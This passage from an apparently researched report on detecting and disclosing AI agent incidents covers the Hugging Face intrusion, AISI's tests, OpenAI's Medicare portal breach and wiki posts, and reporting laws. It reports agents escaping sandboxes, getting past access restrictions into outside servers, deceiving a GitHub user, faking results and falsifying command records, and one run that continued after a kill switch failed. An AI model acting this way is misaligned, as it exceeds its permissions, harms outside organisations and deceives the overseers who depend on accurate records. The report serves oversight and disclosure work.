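| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, from a security alert and the agents' files | 9 days |
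| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, from a look-back review | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Anthropic, while preparing material for METR | About 6 to 8 months |

Live monitoring of the agent gave by far the shortest detection time, and incidents found only in a later review had the longest. The September run was detected quickly, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that it continued for another two and a half hours after the "kill switch" failed, until engineers stopped it by hand.

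An average time to detection from this table would be misleading because the table contains only incidents that somebody eventually found. If Anthropic had not searched its records, its four cases would be missing and detection would appear to take nine days at most.

### How much goes unseen?

Anthropic's second scan found all four known serious incidents, but this gives only limited reassurance that it missed no others. A scan that caught only half of all serious incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that caught three-quarters would have a 32% chance. The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like, so it may be worse at finding other kinds of incident.

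Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would be a fairer test, but serious incidents are too rare for it to work well. If one run in 23,500 contains a serious incident, reviewers would have to read about 70,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. It would be more practical to plant incidents and check how many are found, a test that would also suit OpenAI's monitors.

In *Scoop*, an Axios report published on 26 September, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow. The count covered any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts to get round a safeguard. Some cases came from tests in which the developers were trying to make the model misbehave. Most were not known to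 have caused real-world harm.

A definition this broad easily produces large numbers. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, even if all of them failed. Anthropic's look-back, by contrast, reported only break-ins at real organisations. METR has documented 44 incidents, using a definition somewhere between these two. The Decoder says they include agents that escaped from tests, acted against their users' intentions or faked their results.

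The gap between four incidents and tens of thousands is therefore not an estimate of how many break-ins Anthropic missed. To make such counts comparable, developers would have to apply one definition to a stated number of runs and report separately how many attempts succeeded, how many came from tests designed to provoke them, and how many reached somebody outside.

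## Who should be told about an incident, and how soon?

An operator that has stopped its agents may be the only party that knows about the attack. In the invented overnight test, 15 minutes after the alert, the responders asked the website to remove run 17's program. People who had already downloaded it were still in danger until somebody warned them.

### What each audience needs

The table lists who may need to hear about an incident and how soon. The times depend on what each group can do with the information, and no law sets them.

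| Audience | What it needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms affected | What the agent did, when, from which addresses and with which accounts | Within hours of finding that they were a target |
| The platform the agent used | Account names, and the location of every post and file | At the same time |
| The model's developer | The transcript, the model version and the safeguards that were off | The same day |
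| The maker of flawed software | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | As soon as the operator understands it, in private |
| Authorities | Who is affected, how badly, and whether the attack continues | Within days, or hours if people are in danger |
| Other evaluators | The fault in the test and how to check for it | Once the victims have had their warning |
| The public | What happened, who was affected and what nobody knows yet | Once the news can no longer help an attacker much |

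An affected firm needs only an exact time and a source address to search its logs and check a reported incident within minutes. It can do this before anyone has explained why the agent acted as it did.

A platform can often reach people whom the operator cannot identify. AISI probably had only GitHub usernames for many of the people its agents had dealt with, so it worked with GitHub to notify them. It contacted other affected parties itself. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service.

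Evaluators and developers need to tell each other about incidents, because either may discover one first. AISI ran its own test and could tell Anthropic and OpenAI what their models had done. Irregular, another evaluator, learned of its open connection from a customer's review. A contract for outside testing should require both sides to report incidents.

If an agent breaks in through an unknown flaw in somebody's software, other attackers could use the same flaw. Security researchers usually report such flaws to the maker privately and publish only after the maker has had time to fix them, often up to 90 days, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists circumstances in which the company may publish anyway, such as when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw or when the maker doesn't respond. An agent's own break-in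 is arguably exploitation, but it's a poor reason to publish early if nobody else knows about the flaw.

### How quickly operators told people in 2026

| Incident | Operator recognised it | Affected parties heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July, with a technical report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 23–24 July | Two of the three organisations by 30 July | 30 July |
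| AISI's cyber test | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August, with a technical report |
| Australian Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from the Australian government |
| Posts on a German wiki | Some weeks before 4 September | Not reported | 4 September, from outside researchers |

OpenAI was the quickest to go public, after the Hugging Face breach, but it had little choice because Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July and was already tracing it. OpenAI's first statement was short, and its technical report followed five weeks later. AISI waited a week and then published a much fuller account, before any outsider had publicly linked the GitHub activity to a government test.

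OpenAI handled the wiki incident very differently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion had gone through its ordinary security response.

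The two cases do differ, because the posts did not involve breaking into anyone's production systems. But a website's owner has an interest in knowing that a company's agents have filled it with messages, whichever team at the company handles the matter. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. This suggests that outside pressure affects how soon a developer discloses an incident. There are too few cases to be sure, and Anthropic's July disclosure is a counterexample, since the two victims it had reached did not know that anyone had broken in.

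OpenAI responded to the criticism on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of earlier misbehaviour. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no fixed time for larger investigations.

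These targets are much shorter than OpenAI's earlier delays. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered one of the six cases on 9 August, another on 9 July and others on 25 May. The cases therefore went unpublished for 38 to 114 days.

Cases that affect outsiders go on the track without a deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice on this track "as soon as possible", as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. There are good reasons not to rush publication, such as the risk that a victim hasn't fixed the flaw yet, but none of them applies to a private warning, which needs its own deadline. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 84 days to email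 the agency, according to the Australian prime minister.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The site blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got past the restrictions and opened non-public files.

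In a later email to the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI said the model had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

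The impact may have been small, but the warning was very slow. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament in November, show when each step happened. All times are Australian.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June, between 4 and 5 am) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email (10 September, 2.42 am) | At least 29 days |
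| From the email to its first reader (11 September, 2.12 pm) | 35.5 hours |
| From the first reader to taking the portal offline (15 September, 6 pm) | Just over 4 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office (19 September) | 9 days |

The breach took place on 18 June in the United States. The commonly quoted figure of 84 days counts from that date to the Australian date of the email, but the gap was 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone.

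OpenAI's security team found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs, which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could not have warned anyone before then, but the 29-day delay that followed is harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". By 12 August, however, OpenAI had recorded which site its agent had entered, and that was enough for a warning.

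OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, later conceded that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. Although it is a normal way to report a flaw in a website, it was a poor way for OpenAI to report that its own agent had already used the flaw to enter a government server.

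The wording of OpenAI's message may also have slowed the response. It described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent the first days checking whether it was real. They confirmed it on 15 September with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses), and rated the incident "low" in impact. The agency might have moved faster if the message had opened with the intrusion, its date and the commands the agent had run.

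Some of the delay was on the Australian side. Services Australia didn't tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for digital intelligence and cybersecurity, until 15 September. The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day and helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco, which took place five days later. An operator could avoid most of this delay by writing to the national cybersecurity agency as well as the victim, and by naming an engineer who will answer the phone that day.

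OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email. The operator's duty to warn is more important in such a case because the victim is unlikely to learn of the breach any other way.

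### A partial notice or an accurate one?

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. It is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day.

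Suppose an operator suspects that its agents entered the systems of 100 organisations, and four weeks of checking would show that they entered 60. If the operator tells all 100 immediately, the 40 that were not entered will each waste perhaps a day searching their logs. Waiting for the results would leave the other 60 unaware for four weeks that anyone had been inside their systems.

Those 1,680 days may be harmless if the agents have stopped and nobody else knows the way in, but the operator can't assume either, because an agent may have left a program running or posted a stolen password on a public website. Victims also lose evidence before they are told. Services Australia used its own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI's email said. An organisation that kept its logs for two months would have had none left from June.

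Early statements can contain mistakes. Anthropic's first disclosure missed a fourth incident, and AISI's statement that no agent had attacked its systems now looks doubtful. Waiting might not have prevented either mistake, because both were found through a later analysis done for another purpose. Operators can limit the damage by stating as fact in a first notice only what they have observed, labeling suspicions as such, and issuing dated corrections.

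A first notice must also be easy to check, particularly if the recipient gets hoaxes too. It could include the exact time of a connection, the address it came from and the name of a file the agent created. The recipient could confirm these details from its own records, and almost no hoaxer could supply all three.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warned NIST's May workshop against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), add that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. Both points are fair, though the forum's members would be doing the reporting. The first point doesn't count against a short early notice followed by a longer report once there has been time for analysis.

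### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the models trained with the most compute to report any "critical safety incident". It defines four kinds, three of which involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their modification or theft; death or injury from loss of control of a model; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

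The fourth kind, which requires no injury or damage, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's definition but gives developers much less time.

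The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI has signed the code, according to The Next Web.

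S. 5601 is still a bill in the US Senate. Two senators introduced it on 29 September 2026 to cover the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). It would apply to suppliers that hold or seek defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

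| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
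| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| S. 5601 (US bill) | Anything that presents an acute national security risk | 72 hours | The Defense Department, which must tell two congressional committees within seven days |

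The EU code also deals with the conflict between speed and accuracy. The provider sends a short first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Companies first decide for themselves whether an event counts as an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company triages and investigates each possible incident, then analyses whether any law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Under this framework, telling a victim is a matter of judgement, considered in the same step as reports to regulators.

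### The AISI and Medicare cases under these rules

None of the four would have required AISI to report, because they apply to developers and suppliers of AI, and AISI is a government evaluator. Any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models AISI was testing.

Under California's rules, those two companies probably had nothing to report. The agents injured nobody, and they deceived a stranger on GitHub rather than their developer. The EU code comes only slightly closer to applying, because an agent briefly had access to an outsider's isolated environment, but it would be hard to call that a serious breach. S. 5601 would have applied only if there had been an acute risk to national security, and nothing in AISI's account suggests one.

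The Medicare case is a better test because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and its agent did get in. SB 53 still would not have covered it, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's act probably would not have covered it either, even if it had been in force.

It is less clear how the EU code applies. Running commands on a government server without permission might be a serious cybersecurity breach, although Australia rated the incident as low in impact. If it was one, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline passed on 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers an unreleased model that OpenAI was using internally. OpenAI's framework says it covers internal use only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

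S. 5601 would hardly apply to a breach of Australian health statistics. The bill separately requires reports of material incidents affecting the security of a supplier's models, such as theft or sabotage. That wording describes incidents in which the model is the target, but in both of these cases the model was the attacker.

An incident without proven harm would therefore rarely count. The main exception is SB 53's rule on deception. The July agents at OpenAI that falsified records of their commands come closer to meeting it than anything at AISI or Services Australia. They falsified the records during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception, but it is debatable whether a few crude experiments show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

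None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Reports go to authorities in Sacramento, New York, Brussels or Washington, which may or may not pass them on. Data-protection laws generally place the duty to report a breach on the organisation that holds the data, so they would not help when that organisation doesn't know about the breach. The October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies recommends telling affected parties, but it is voluntary.

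Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told an inquiry there that it would welcome this. A useful law would set two deadlines. If an agent entered an outside system, its developer or evaluator would have to warn the system's owner within, say, 72 hours of finding out, whether or not there was harm. Authorities could receive a fuller account later. The duty to warn owners would be fairly easy to apply, because the developer or evaluator would only need to establish that its agent got in.

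### Sharing between developers, and near-misses

Developers can also tell one another about incidents even when no law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this information sharing from incident reporting. Developers share information continuously and in several directions to help everyone prevent future incidents. An incident report is a formal notice that usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. The forum runs channels for sharing and is not involved in mandatory reporting.

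The forum's members exchange information about flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that leaves its test doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, although it may exploit a flaw or reveal a dangerous capability in the process. The forum should add control incidents as a fourth category. It advises governments to make sure that sharing information doesn't accidentally trigger a duty to report, since lawyers would then tell their companies to share less.

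OpenAI has said that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Common criteria would matter because each company now decides what counts as an incident, so the company with the most candid staff may appear to have the most dangerous models.

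The opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes reporting near-misses too, using a short, structured record that organisations in different countries could compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already distinguishes AI incidents that cause harm from hazards that plausibly could. But its monitor collects cases from the news, so it misses failures that happen in private tests and are never made public.

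A near-miss report would have been especially useful for the Irregular tests. Suppose somebody had noticed early in 2026 that a supposedly offline environment could reach the internet, before any agent had used the connection. Nobody would have been harmed, and none of the four rules would have required a report. But a one-page report to Irregular's customers could have led them to check their own tests months before Anthropic found the first break-ins.

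Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A draft programme for the US Defense Department takes a similar approach to AI. According to a law firm's summary, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, it would encourage people to report in good faith without punishment, protect sensitive information and circulate the lessons. Service members, civilian employees and contractors at any level could use it.

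Developers have reason to want protection, because a frank internal account of a mistake can be used as evidence against them in court. But immunity for break-ins at other companies would leave victims without a remedy. The aviation rule sensibly gives protection for near-misses but not for accidents.

A more awkward problem is that developers could produce tens of thousands of records that nobody would read if they reported every failed attempt to get round a safeguard. Reporting only events that pose a foreseeable or imminent risk to outsiders, or that involve new kinds of behaviour, would keep the number manageable. Eurasia Review also mentions cost and suggests common templates and shared facilities so that smaller evaluators can take part.

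### What a report should contain

The table fills in such a template for the overnight test. The details are invented, like the incident.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Set-up | 40 agents, all on one named model version, with the cyber classifier off. The gateway allowed downloads from three websites. The full task instructions are attached. |
| Limit crossed | The agent in run 17 created an account on one of the websites and posted a program for its users. Nothing in the task allowed this. |
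| How staff noticed | A gateway rule detected an upload. |
| Times | Upload at 02:10. First responder online at 02:17. All other runs paused by 02:23. Request to the website at 02:25. All times are British summer time, from the gateway's clock. |
| Containment | One machine did not pause, so a responder isolated it. Staff revoked every credential that the 40 machines could read. |
| Effects | Four people downloaded the program. The website has contacted all of them, and two have replied that they did not run it. |
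| Unknowns | Whether the other two ran it, and whether the agent believed the website was part of the test. |
| Restart | Not yet approved. |

An incident report should describe the test set-up, including the exact instructions and which safeguards were off, so that other evaluators can judge whether their own tests have the same weakness. It should also give the number of runs that staff checked. AISI gave this number, so outsiders can calculate rates from its figures. OpenAI warned readers not to treat its six September reports as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

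If staff noticed an incident by luck, the report should spend more than a line explaining how. If AISI had left out the agent's use of Tor, for example, readers might have concluded that ordinary monitoring is enough.

Reports should separate observations from explanations. Eurasia Review makes this one of its main requirements, and adds that an agent's fluent account of its own conduct cannot replace logs and statements from the people affected. The transcripts are still valuable evidence of what an agent intended, but that evidence should go under a separate heading from what the agent did.

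Operators should state what they don't know, even when this is embarrassing, because readers may take silence as reassurance. "We found no evidence of access to patient records" is much more informative if the report also lists which logs the investigators read and which no longer existed.

### What to leave out of the public version

A detailed report can help attackers as well as defenders. Working attack code, valid credentials, personal data and the location of an unfixed flaw should go only to people who need them. Eurasia Review recommends a confidential technical report for regulators and affected operators, alongside a public summary of the incident's scope, consequences and repairs.

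The public version can omit the sequence of commands and still be useful to other evaluators. They need to know that agents got out through a shared package service, so that they can check their own. Keeping the general weakness secret would protect them very little, because their agents may find it without having read about it.

Companies can misuse this exception to remove details that are merely embarrassing. An outside reviewer who has read the full text can say whether the omissions matter, as METR and Redwood did for the July intrusion.

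Victims may also want an incident kept quiet. On 18 September, staff in Gallagher's office read about OpenAI's new publication deadlines and worried that the company would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer of Services Australia, said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing unless both sides consented. A short delay was reasonable because the agency was still hardening an old system and checking its logs. But a permanent veto would let any embarrassed organisation stop others with the same weakness from learning about the incident. An operator could instead name a publication date in its first notice, perhaps 30 days away, and postpone it only if the victim shows that a specific flaw is still open.
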